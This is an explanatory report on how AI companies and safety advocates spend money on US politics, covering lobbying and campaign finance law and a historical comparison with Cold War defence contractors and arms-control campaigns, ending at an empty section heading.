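# AI industry political spending and its effect on AI safety advocacy

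## How money enters American politics, and what each side wants from AI policy

Since 2023, AI companies and their investors have become large spenders in American politics. They employ lobbyists, campaign against state bills that would regulate AI, press Congress for a federal law to override such bills, and pay for election advertising. Safety advocates, who want binding rules on the most capable AI systems because these might cause severe harm, fund campaigns on the other side. In the 2026 congressional elections, the two sides had rival networks of political committees, Leading the Future for the industry and Public First for stricter rules. Public First got much of its money from Anthropic, an AI company.

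It is hard to judge from the published sums alone how much a shortage of money holds the advocates back. American law treats payments to lobbyists differently from donations to candidates or spending on television advertisements, and some of the money never appears in public records under the donor's name.

### The legal channels

Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence policy. Federal law doesn't cap what a company may spend on lobbying, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires disclosure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks compliance every year. As GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) explains, a person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a paying client and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their work for that client over three months. A lobbying firm must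 register a client if it receives, or expects to receive, more than $3,500 from that client in a quarter for lobbying. A company with in-house lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Each quarter, registrants report the client, the individual lobbyists, the general issue areas, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the income or expenses. Lobbyists also report certain political contributions twice a year.

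The quarterly form lists a total sum and the subjects lobbied on, but doesn't divide the total among them. If a company lobbies on chip exports, taxes and AI safety bills, outsiders can only guess at the share that went to safety bills. The Act doesn't cover lobbying of state legislatures, and each state has its own rules. Otherwise, the figures seem fairly sound. GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of quarterly reports, although about 7 percent of contribution reports left out at least one contribution. The law does not require GAO to look for organisations that should have registered but never did.

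Gifts to candidates face much tighter limits. Regulations of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, bar a corporation from giving its own money to a federal candidate or coordinating election spending with one. A corporation may sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which gives limited sums directly to candidates. According to the FEC's guide to company PACs, the company may control the PAC and pay its running and fundraising costs, but the PAC's money must be kept in a bank account separate from the company treasury. The donors are individuals, mostly the company's executives and shareholders.

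According to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), an individual may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year, and an established PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so one company's PAC can ordinarily give a candidate at most $10,000. An individual may also give a candidate up to $3,500 per election directly. Committees must name anyone who gives more than $200.

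On June 30, during the 2026 campaign, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not limit what parties spend in coordination with their candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The law firm Covington pointed out in *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) that the ruling left the limits on corporate PACs and individual donors unchanged, and corporations could still give to outside groups.

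The largest of those outside groups are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They exist because of two court rulings in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not stop corporations and unions from spending on elections independently of candidates, reasoning that such spending does not corrupt. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to contributions, concluding that those made to groups that only spend independently cannot corrupt either, so Congress may not cap them.

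Super PACs make independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Other filers* defines as spending on communications that expressly advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, without coordination with a campaign. Under the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, individuals, corporations, unions and other committees may give super PACs unlimited amounts. Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not contribute at all. The ban on contractors matters for AI companies that sell directly to government agencies, but their executives and shareholders may still give their own money.

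Super PACs must report their donors to the FEC, but the original source of the money may remain undisclosed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The *AI Policy FEC Tracker*, a database run by Transformer, a publication on AI politics, collects receipts, payments and independent expenditures from the committees' reports, along with the rapid reports they file within a day of large late spending. Because all of its data come from the FEC, it cannot capture lobbying or nonprofit advertising that falls outside election law.

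That nonprofit is usually a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation named after a section of the tax code. Anyone may give to it, including corporations. It may do some political work as long as this is not its primary activity, and it generally need not name its donors publicly. Political Law Briefing (2025) notes that contribution limits do not apply to such groups, which some people call "dark money". They must still report independent expenditures, for which older guidance in the FEC's *Resources for Other Filers* set the threshold at $250 per election in a calendar year. The FEC's *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees* acknowledges that a later court case, *CREW v. FEC*, changed what these spenders must disclose. They now have to name donors who gave to influence federal elections, but donors to a group's general funds can still stay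 unnamed.

Issue advertising argues for a policy, or praises or attacks an official's position, without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate. A typical example is "Tell Senator Smith to protect American innovation." Companies, nonprofits and individuals may spend unlimited amounts on it. Federal election disclosure rules apply mainly to broadcast, cable and satellite ads that name a candidate in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election. Sponsors file nothing with the FEC for issue ads that run outside those windows, or for most issue ads that run online.

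Since May 2025 the FEC has been unable to enforce any of these election rules because it needs four commissioners for a quorum and had only two. Its staff still collected and published reports, but CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) found that the agency could not open investigations, impose fines, write rules or give formal advice, and that its backlog of enforcement cases had grown from 154 to 307 in a year. UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, a second-hand account of reporting by The Independent and The New York Times, indicates that the vacancies outlasted the November election. The 2026 figures are therefore self-reported by committees that were unlikely to be penalized soon for errors.

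### An invented donation, step by step

Suppose an AI company, Northgate, wants to help defeat a House candidate who supports strict AI rules, but does not want its name on the attack. It gives $2 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Jobs for Tomorrow. The nonprofit keeps $500,000 for its own work and gives $1.5 million to a super PAC called Heartland Future, which spends $1.2 million on a television ad. All the names and sums are fictional.

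| Step | Public record | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate gives $2 million to Jobs for Tomorrow | The nonprofit's annual tax return, often a year or more later | The nonprofit's total income, without Northgate's name |
| Jobs for Tomorrow gives $1.5 million to Heartland Future | The super PAC's regular report to the FEC | The nonprofit's name, the date and the amount |
| Heartland Future buys the advertisement for $1.2 million | The super PAC's report of independent expenditures, usually within 24 or 48 hours | The amount, the firm it paid, and the candidate it opposed |
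| A voter watches the advertisement | The notice on the screen | The name Heartland Future |

A voter who looked up Heartland Future would find Jobs for Tomorrow listed as a donor, but would not learn that the money came from Northgate unless Northgate or the nonprofit chose to disclose it. If Northgate had donated directly to the super PAC, its name would have appeared in the second record. The law also does not require the advertisement to mention AI, so it could attack the candidate over taxes or immigration.

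Federal law forbids donors to contribute in someone else's name. If Northgate had told Jobs for Tomorrow to pass the money on, both might have broken that rule, but proving it would take an investigation. A roughly similar dispute arose in Texas in 2026, over a race unconnected to AI. Mondaq's *Compliance Notes* (2026) summarises a complaint by James Talarico's Senate campaign about a nonprofit, Preserve Texas, that gave more than $1 million to a super PAC backing his opponent, Ken Paxton. The complaint alleged that Paxton's campaign treasurer had set up and controlled the nonprofit. Preserve Texas denied the allegations and said it operated independently. The FEC lacked a quorum, so it could not decide who was right.

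### Preemption and the aims of each side

Much of the money in AI politics is spent over whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can cancel state AI rules by saying so in a statute, and courts can set aside a state rule that conflicts with a federal one. The effect depends heavily on how the federal law is written. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states require more, as it does with the minimum wage. It can also set a maximum that no state may exceed, or forbid state rules without writing any federal rule to replace them.

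A company that offers the same AI model in every state has ordinary commercial reasons to want one rule. State legislatures may define the same term differently or require separate reports on separate timetables, and the legal costs burden a small company more than a large one. A developer also cannot easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state may in practice set terms for the whole country. Politically, one Congress is easier to lobby than fifty legislatures. Congress also passes few laws, so a federal ban on state rules that doesn't replace them with federal ones could leave the field unregulated for years. That outcome would appeal to a company that wants no rules at all. Such a company can use the same language in public as one that sincerely wants a uniform standard, and only the text of the bills they support distinguishes them.

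The industry groups say they want one national framework instead of a "patchwork" of state laws. They argue that conflicting rules would burden start-ups and slow American companies in their competition with China. Safety advocates reply that a framework's value depends on what it requires, and that states should not give up their powers for a promise that Congress will act later. Some of them would accept preemption of state laws in exchange for strong federal rules, so the disagreement is mostly about how strong the federal standard should be and whether it should come at the same time as the ban on state laws.

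Safety advocates mainly want rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They want each developer to publish a safety plan that explains which severe dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds one. They also want developers to report serious incidents to the government, so that regulators don't have to learn of them from the press, and to undergo audits, in which outsiders check whether a developer follows its own plan. Of the advocates' demands, liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, tends to worry companies most because its cost has no obvious upper limit. Publishing a plan may cost a developer little if it already writes such documents. A company can therefore consistently support a disclosure bill and oppose a liability bill.

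### Counter-mobilization and ordinary lobbying

Counter-mobilization is organised political effort in response to another group's campaign. In AI policy, it means industry's response to advocates of safety rules. The idea comes from sociology. In 1996, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg described countermovements as networks of people and organisations that share many of the concerns of the movement they oppose. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) quotes the definition, in which such networks "make competing claims on the state on matters of policy and politics" and compete for the attention of the press and the public.

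Brulle and Aronczyk cite Gale's finding that countermovements typically represent economic interests that a new movement directly threatens. Brulle (2022) treats the coalitions that fossil fuel companies and their trade associations built against mandatory carbon cuts as one large component of a wider climate countermovement. Brulle and Aronczyk add that commercial interest was not the only motive, since free-market think tanks and foundations joined out of conviction. Something similar could hold for AI. An investor may oppose regulation both because it threatens his returns and because he thinks it is bad for the country, and disclosure forms do not record these motives.

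Companies can lobby without an opposing movement, for instance when they seek a tax credit or a government contract. Even joint action by an industry is not necessarily counter-mobilization. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, 2025) defines the term in its title as cooperation between competing firms in a shared interest, without mentioning an opponent. In Brulle and Aronczyk's history, the American Petroleum Institute responded to general unease about big companies in 1946 by starting a $2 million public relations campaign to win the goodwill of local residents. In the 1960s, the chemical industry attacked the methods and findings of Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* had turned the public against pesticides. Only the chemical industry's campaign clearly fits the definition of counter-mobilization, because it answered a particular critic who had a specific demand on the government.

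One test for counter-mobilization is whether the industry would have made the same effort if the advocates had never campaigned. Nobody can observe this directly, but counter-mobilization is more likely if an organisation appears soon after a safety bill, targets the bill's sponsors, names the advocates as its opponents, or appeals to voters as well as officials. None of these signs is conclusive, because a company may fight a bill simply to avoid the expense, whoever wrote it.

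A show of public support is particularly weak evidence of who is behind a campaign. In *Grassroots for Hire*, the sociologist Edward Walker describes consultants whom Fortune 500 firms hire to organise citizens against regulation or protest. According to the reference entry *counter-movement*, counter-movements may express spontaneous public feeling or be fronts for interest groups.

Each side's victories can also mobilise the other. Staggenborg's *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024) traces this pattern. *Roe v. Wade* energised opponents of abortion in 1973, and the ruling that overturned it in 2022 energised supporters of abortion rights. After a mixed Supreme Court decision in 1992, both sides said they had lost, probably because a threat brings in supporters. Likewise, an AI super PAC that announces a large budget can help its opponents raise money.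 Whether a given sum is a first move or a reply depends on the order of events, which may differ between a state bill and a congressional race.

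## Defence contractors and the campaigns for arms control, 1960s to 1980s

During the Cold War, scientists, churches and peace groups repeatedly campaigned against the missiles, bombers and radars that American defence contractors built. Some campaigns sought to cancel a single weapon, others to halt the nuclear arms race altogether. The contractors had far more money than the campaigners, yet they lost some of these fights and came within a vote of losing another. It is hard to tell how much their money mattered, because presidents, the Pentagon and many members of Congress often wanted the same weapons for their own reasons.

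### How contractors gained influence

The best-known account of the contractors' political power is *The Iron Triangle* (1981) by Adams, a political scientist. He studied eight companies: Boeing, General Dynamics, Grumman, Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas, Northrop, Rockwell International and United Technologies. He examined each company's Washington office, PAC, hiring of former officials and seats on federal advisory committees. The triangle is the contractors, the executive branch and Congress. Adams argued that people and money circulated among the three and that outsiders with other views could not get in. He was not a neutral observer. According to the Wilson Center's *Gordon Adams*, he directed military research from 1976 to 1982 at the Council on Economic Priorities, a research group that often criticised Pentagon spending.

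A contractor that had designed a strategic bomber could sell it only to the United States government, so a single decision in Washington could make or ruin a product line. Few AI companies depend so heavily on one customer. The Pentagon in turn relied on a small number of suppliers. Multinational Monitor's *Defense Contracts* (1982) reported that the Defense Department paid its 100 largest contractors $64.7 billion in fiscal 1981, 28 percent more than the year before. The top eight received $24.4 billion, or 37.7 percent of the total. Adams had studied five of those eight companies.

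Big weapons also contain parts from many suppliers, and each supplier employs voters in somebody's district. Members of Congress who vote to protect those jobs don't need a donation to persuade them. Adams described how companies asked employees, shareholders, subcontractors and the towns around their plants to press Congress on the company's behalf. In a 1986 essay for the Army War College, *The Role of Lobbyists in the Defense Budget and Procurement Process*, Rock, an army lieutenant colonel, suggested that this local interest might outweigh every other influence on defence votes. His example was the A-7 attack aircraft, which Congress kept buying after the Air Force wanted no more.

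People also moved between government and the contractors. The Defense Department had to send the Senate an annual list of senior staff and military retirees who had gone to work for contractors, and of people who had moved the other way. By Rock's account, about 540 people a year went from defence to industry in the early 1980s, and about 25 went in the opposite direction. The true numbers were probably higher, since a 1975 study had found that roughly a third of those who should have reported did not, and the list left out congressional staff. Rock describes one congressional adviser, John Stirk, whom General Dynamics hired while he was advising Senator Robert Morgan on defence. Stirk kept advising the senator, who became a leading supporter of the company's FB-111 bomber. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Morgan would otherwise have opposed the aircraft.

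PACs came later than the other channels. Congress had once barred government contractors from forming them, and it lifted the ban around the time of the campaign finance reforms of 1974. The Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers* reported that Adams's old employer, the Council on Economic Priorities, had counted donations by companies with a stake in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. Nineteen contractor PACs had given lawmakers about $6 million. Lockheed's gave the most, $586,941 in the three years to March 1986, and Rockwell's came second with $457,625. Donations that were large for a congressional campaign were a tiny expense for a company with billions of dollars in contracts.

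Nobody can put a comparable figure on lobbying. The law then in force, passed in 1946, defined it so narrowly that much of the work escaped disclosure, and no office had the power to investigate the reports that did come in. The best evidence comes from audits of what contractors tried to charge the government. In 1977 the Defense Contract Audit Agency examined ten large companies and found that a substantial part of the spending it reviewed had gone on lobbying. Rock lists some of the items:

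| Company | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Marietta | $181,000 | Building rapport with members of Congress from states where it had offices |
| Sperry Univac | $120,000 | Salary, entertainment and other expenses of its Washington public relations manager |
| Lockheed | $22,032 | Travel by executives and their spouses to air shows in Paris and England |
| Rockwell | $17,185 | 100 prints of a film promoting the B-1 bomber |

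In October 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger prohibited contractors from charging the government for lobbying. A Lockheed executive said he had no problem with the rule and didn't expect it to cost the company much. The government still had no agreed definition of lobbying, so contractors and auditors could keep disputing what the rule covered.

The Pentagon also lobbied Congress for weapons, so when one survived a vote, its manufacturer was not the only party that had worked for it. Federal law forbade agencies to spend public money on influencing Congress, but it exempted contacts that a legislator had requested, and each service kept a liaison office for such requests. Rock cites a *U.S. News and World Report* finding that the department spent over $2 million in fiscal 1982 entertaining members of Congress, their staff and their spouses.

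Rock thought that lobbyists did more good than harm, because they gave officials technical information and sometimes brought competition into a purchase. He also reported an argument that critics had exaggerated the contractors' power over Congress. According to this argument, by the time a programme was expensive enough for Congress to examine closely, the Pentagon had already chosen it over its rivals, and a company could affect little more than the number of units bought. But Rock added that contractors were also active earlier, when officials were still deciding what to build.

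### The Safeguard vote of 1969

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to destroy incoming missiles before they land. In the late 1960s the interceptors carried nuclear warheads. The Johnson administration initially planned fifteen bases for a system called Sentinel, and Pentagon officials decided to put several of them in large metropolitan areas. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes how scientists informed and helped to organise residents who did not want nuclear weapons near their homes. Daniel Fink, one of the two officials responsible for the siting, later said he had not foreseen the outcry and would have moved the bases further out.

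In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos far from the cities. By then the opposition had become national. The Federation of American Scientists joined a coalition that already included the peace group SANE, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the National Council of Churches and the Union of American Hebrew Congregations. These organisations could offer members, local branches and some moral authority to the campaign, but little money.

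They also had experts who could contradict the Pentagon in public. *Invoking the Experts*, another chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, quotes a dispute over a report on Safeguard by a panel of outside advisers, the O'Neill committee. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said the report had found that the equipment would do the job the department wanted. The physicist Sidney Drell, who had sat on the panel, replied that Foster was crediting it with recommendations it had never made. Senators could rarely judge a radar themselves, so a rebuttal from one of the Pentagon's own advisers helped Safeguard's opponents considerably.

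Safeguard's supporters had their own citizens' group, the Citizens Committee for Peace with Security. It bought newspaper advertisements claiming that a large majority of Americans wanted an ABM system, and critics reported that some of the signatories had ties to defence contractors. The reported ties are relevant to the committee's independence, but they don't establish that the companies paid for the advertisements, since executives may have signed out of conviction.

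The Senate Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by 10 votes to 7. According to Time, a military bill of more than $20 billion included $759.1 million for the first steps of deployment. In a cable that appears in the University of Toronto's *30 June 1969*, the Canadian ambassador told Ottawa that opponents would file a minority report, and that few observers could remember this happening before with a major defence system. He expected a floor vote of perhaps 51 to 49.

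He was almost exactly right. On 6 August the Senate voted on three amendments. Senator Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican who opposed Safeguard, first proposed banning both research on it and its deployment, and lost heavily. The other opponents then persuaded her to offer a version that still allowed research on different ABM systems. When that failed on a tie, they fell back on the Cooper–Hart amendment, which would have allowed research but not deployment. The 1968 and 1970 votes in the table below come from Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* and other entries in its roll-call database. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* gives the result of the first Smith amendment.

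| Date | Proposal | For–against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1968 | Bar ABM funds for a year | 34–52 | Voteview |
| August 1969 | First Smith amendment | 11–89 | Time |
| August 1969 | Second Smith amendment | 50–50 | Voteview |
| August 1969 | Cooper–Hart amendment | 49–51 | Voteview |
| August 1970 | Remove $322.2 million for additional Safeguard sites | 47–52 | Voteview |

The second Smith amendment failed on a tied vote, because an amendment needs a majority. Vice President Spiro Agnew then added his vote against it, making the count 50–51, and he often gets the credit for saving Safeguard, although, as Time noted, the tie had already defeated the amendment. One senator changing sides would have stopped the programme.

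The shift between 1968 and 1969 is difficult to explain by contractor spending. The companies had as much to gain from the ABM in both years, yet the opposition grew from 34 votes to 50. The two proposals were not identical, and more senators were absent in 1968, but a change of that size fits better with the revolt in the cities and the growing distrust of the military during the Vietnam War. Time reported that Nixon, on the winning side, quietly lobbied dozens of senators without making the vote a test of party loyalty.

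Safeguard's opponents got much of what they wanted through the ABM Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and which limited each country to two sites. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. Safeguard's supporters could claim some of the credit. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kenneth Rush called the system a "catalyst" for the agreement, meaning that the Soviets bargained because the Americans were building. The Army finished a single site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976.

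### Rockwell's B-1 bomber

Rockwell was the main contractor for the B-1, a long-range nuclear bomber meant to replace the Air Force's ageing B-52. Religious and peace groups, including the American Friends Service Committee, organised a national campaign against the B-1 in the 1970s. Rockwell urged its employees, shareholders and suppliers to write to Congress. The film in the 1977 audit, *The Threat, What Can We Do?*, was part of this effort.

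Jimmy Carter criticised Rockwell's B-1 bomber as wasteful when he ran for president in 1976. On 30 June 1977 he cancelled production, preferring to arm existing B-52s with cruise missiles. The House had just voted to keep the production money, but the final decision was Carter's, and contracts in many congressional districts gave Rockwell little influence over him. However, the prototypes kept flying and research funding continued, so a later president could revive the bomber without starting from scratch.

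In October 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered 100 bombers of a revised design, the B-1B, at an estimated cost of $20.5 billion. Both chambers of Congress voted by wide margins against removing the money. Rockwell's persistence probably helped to keep the programme alive between the two decisions, but Reagan had campaigned on rearmament, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made many voters more willing to pay for it. Rockwell's PAC gave its $457,625 after Reagan's decision, so those donations are not evidence of why the programme was revived. They might have been meant to protect a contract Rockwell already had, or to reward members who had supported it.

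Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, compared the demand for defence spending in different congressional districts in 1980 with how their representatives voted in 1981. His statistical estimate was that public demand had added almost $17 billion, about 10 percent, to the Pentagon's appropriation for fiscal 1982. Contractors' advertising may have shaped public opinion, but the estimate suggests that companies selling weapons in 1981 largely had voters' support.

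### The nuclear freeze and the MX missile

Public opinion soon became less helpful to them. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal, known as the freeze, was simple enough to put to voters, and in November 1982 they approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that held a statewide vote. The House had rejected a freeze resolution that August by 204 to 202, but it passed a new version on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149.

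Twenty days later the same House voted 239 to 186 to release $625 million for the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads and the kind of weapon a freeze would have stopped. Since the House has 435 seats, at least 82 members must have voted for both the freeze and the MX money.

Contractors with MX work in a member's district are one possible explanation. Two other possible explanations do not involve contractors. The freeze resolution was not binding and cancelled no weapon, so a member could please the movement while giving up little. And in April a presidential commission had recommended 100 MX missiles together with a new approach to arms control, which gave moderate Democrats a reason to see a vote for the MX as a vote for negotiations.

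The Reagan administration led the public opposition to the freeze. Contractors mostly lobbied on individual programmes, because they had less reason to fight a resolution than a cut in a particular programme. This was ordinary lobbying more than counter-mobilization, since a missile manufacturer would have lobbied the same committees without a freeze campaign.

The movement's allies did better once they proposed a specific limit. In May 1985 the Senate voted 78 to 20, according to Voteview, for Senator Sam Nunn's amendment restricting the MX programme, and Congress eventually held deployment to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan had requested. In *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (1991), Lindsay used the MX as one of four case studies and found that Congress's influence over nuclear weapons had increased dramatically since the 1960s. That increase gave both contractors and their opponents more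 reason to seek influence in Congress.

### What the advocates could spend

The arms control movement was raising money for election campaigns before defence contractors had PACs. The physicist Leo Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World in 1962. It recommended Senate candidates, often in small states where campaigns were cheap, and asked supporters to write cheques directly to them. That year it backed George McGovern in South Dakota, who won by 597 votes. The margin was so small that donations from the Council's supporters could have decided the race, as could many other kinds of help. The Council created PeacePAC, a committee for House races, in 1982, and freeze campaigners set up Freeze Voter for the 1984 elections.

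Wealthy individuals paid for some of the research and publicity. In *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 1*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, examined the finances of groups linked to the Fund for Peace. It quoted minutes from November 1978 in which Stewart Mott, an heir to a General Motors fortune, pledged $50,000 a year for two years to one of them if others gave two dollars for each of his. Heritage wrote to discredit these groups and dwelt on alleged Soviet connections, so readers should be cautious about its choice of facts, but a sum taken from minutes is more reliable than its conclusions.

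For comparison, Lockheed's PAC alone gave an average of about $196,000 a year in the mid-1980s. The two figures give only a rough idea of the imbalance, since they come from different years and one paid for publicity while the other went to candidates. The imbalance is much larger with the contractors' Washington offices, advertising and entertainment included. The campaigners partly made up for this with volunteers, congregations and scientists who testified without a fee.

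### Advocacy groups on the contractors' side

Two organisations argued publicly for more weapons and against arms treaties. Critics often described both as instruments of the arms industry, but the evidence for this is uneven.

The American Security Council began in the 1950s by selling companies subscriptions to its files on suspected communists, which they used to screen staff. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Anti-Reds Dominate War Group* called it a private blacklist operation that had expanded into a research organisation. The Council later campaigned for missile defence and against SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Corporate subscriptions are a matter of record, and critics named large contractors among the Council's supporters. But a company might have subscribed only to screen its staff, and a list of members does not show how much each gave to a particular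 campaign.

The article was in fact about another body, the Citizens Committee for Peace with Freedom in Vietnam, whose name is easily confused with the Safeguard committee's. It found that hard-line anti-communism was the closest thing the 103 charter members had to a shared trait. People with that outlook would have supported a strong defence whether or not anyone paid them, much like the free-market think tanks in Brulle and Aronczyk's history of opposition to environmental rules.

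Former officials and academics founded the Committee on the Present Danger in 1976 to warn that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, and it became one of the most effective opponents of SALT II. Its stated policy was to refuse money from defence contractors. One of its co-chairmen, David Packard, had co-founded Hewlett-Packard, which sold electronics to the military, and critics saw this as a way around the policy. But Packard had also been deputy secretary of defense, and his company's sales do not fully explain his views on Soviet power. That contractors financed the Committee is therefore an allegation, and it conflicts with the Committee's stated policy. The Committee's influence came more from the standing of its members, several of whom took senior posts under Reagan.

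### What the studies of votes found

A simple comparison of donations and votes is misleading because a PAC tends to give to members who already agree with it. Lockheed, for example, may give to members because they already vote for its aircraft. Fleisher (1993), in *PAC Contributions and Congressional Voting on National Defense*, tried to separate the effect of contributions on votes from the effect of votes on contributions in the House of Representatives. He used two-stage least squares, which first predicts the contributions each member receives from other factors and then tests whether the predicted amount is related to the member's votes.

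Ideology had by far the stronger influence. Contractors' contributions still had a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would seldom produce, but Fleisher called it marginal. The effect was larger among members with weaker ideological leanings than among firm liberals or conservatives. He concluded that the money could still change the outcome of a close vote. The most famous close vote, on Safeguard, took place before contractors could legally run PACs.

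Wayman (1985), in *Arms Control and Strategic Arms Voting in the U.S. Senate*, found a similar pattern in senators' support for defence spending and arms control from 1967 to 1983. Senators who stayed in office through the 1970s took the same side on SALT II as they had on the ABM a decade earlier. A senator's record also had little relation to his predecessor's or to that of the other senator from the same state, which counts against the idea that the local economy dictates votes. Indicators of the military-industrial complex (the supposed alliance of armed forces and arms makers) were at best weakly related to senators' positions in the 1970s. Wayman did find a modest effect of defence PACs in the early 1980s and considered it a cause for concern about the future.

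Local defence contracts have a smaller effect on how members of Congress vote than one might expect. An earlier article, *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, reviewed research on the Senate and reported that members from states with heavy military involvement were only slightly more likely to be hawks. Tests on the House had found little support for such a link. Lindsay's 1990 article on strategic weapons similarly found that members' policy beliefs predicted their votes better than local contracts did.

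*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008) disputes this consensus, using Senate votes from 1947 to 2000. It argues that most scholars counted only what constituents earned from selling goods and services to the military, and overlooked their economic stakes in the wider aims of security policy. A district's exporters, for example, may depend on stable foreign markets. If that is right, economic interests mattered more than the older studies concluded, but these were the interests of whole regional economies, not just weapons makers.

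Tripathi (2000), in *PAC Contributions and Defense Contracting*, tracked defence contractors' donations to House members from 1980 to 1994 and found that the size of the defence budget was a primary factor in how politically active the contractors were, both across the industry and within individual firms. Companies seem to have given more when there was more to win, as one would expect with or without an arms control movement.

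These results rest mostly on floor votes, which researchers can count. *The Phantom Menace*, Jarvis's paper on missile defence in Congress, treats floor voting separately from the less visible work that members do for a programme, because the motives may differ. A member who votes by ideology on the floor can still spend months in committee protecting a local contract. If contractors had most of their influence in committee, or inside the Pentagon before a weapon reached Congress, the vote studies would understate it.

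## Federal lobbying by AI companies and investors, 2023 to 2026

AI companies' quarterly disclosure reports show that their spending on federal lobbying rose quickly from almost nothing. Neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic had a federal lobbyist when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the third quarter of 2026, the two companies together reported spending $3.64 million.

The reports are much better at showing how much a company spent than what it wanted for the money.

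### Reported spending

The table gives federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars. A plus sign marks a minimum, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.2 | 24.4 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | – |
| Alphabet | 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.62 | 4.13 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | – |
| Nvidia | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
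| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 0.12+ | 0.37+ | 1.0+ | – | – | – |

Most of the yearly totals come from Issue One, a bipartisan group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics and adds up each company's filings. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* covers 2025. *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration* (Minkin, 2025) covers 2024 and gives the percentage changes used to calculate the 2023 figures for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft. Nvidia's 2023 figure is the $6.19 million that Issue One counted from December 2022 to the end of 2025, minus its 2024 and 2025 totals. Anthropic's first two totals come from OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles disclosure data, as reported by the Longterm Wiki, and its 2025 total comes from Quartz (2026).

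Anthropic (2026) and Nvidia (2026) reported their first-quarter 2026 lobbying spending in their own filings, and *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) gives the first-quarter figures for OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet. Most second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Infobae (2026) reported the third-quarter figures from the companies' filings, and they were the highest quarterly totals yet for all three companies. Fourth-quarter reports are not due until January 2027.

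In 2023, Meta spent about 17 times as much on federal lobbying as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined, but in the second quarter of 2026 it spent only about a third more. The difference narrowed because the three companies' spending grew faster than Meta's. Microsoft's spending fell slightly over the same period. Nvidia had the largest single increase, to nearly eight times its 2024 total. It did not register in-house lobbyists until March 2025, so some of the increase may be work it previously did not have to report.

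Only partial figures are available for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI start-ups. The firm first registered to lobby in the third quarter of 2023 and reported spending $120,000 (Axios, 2023). It spent $370,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and $650,000 in the first quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025). It paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, so its total for the year was at least that much.

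### Conflicting figures for OpenAI and Meta

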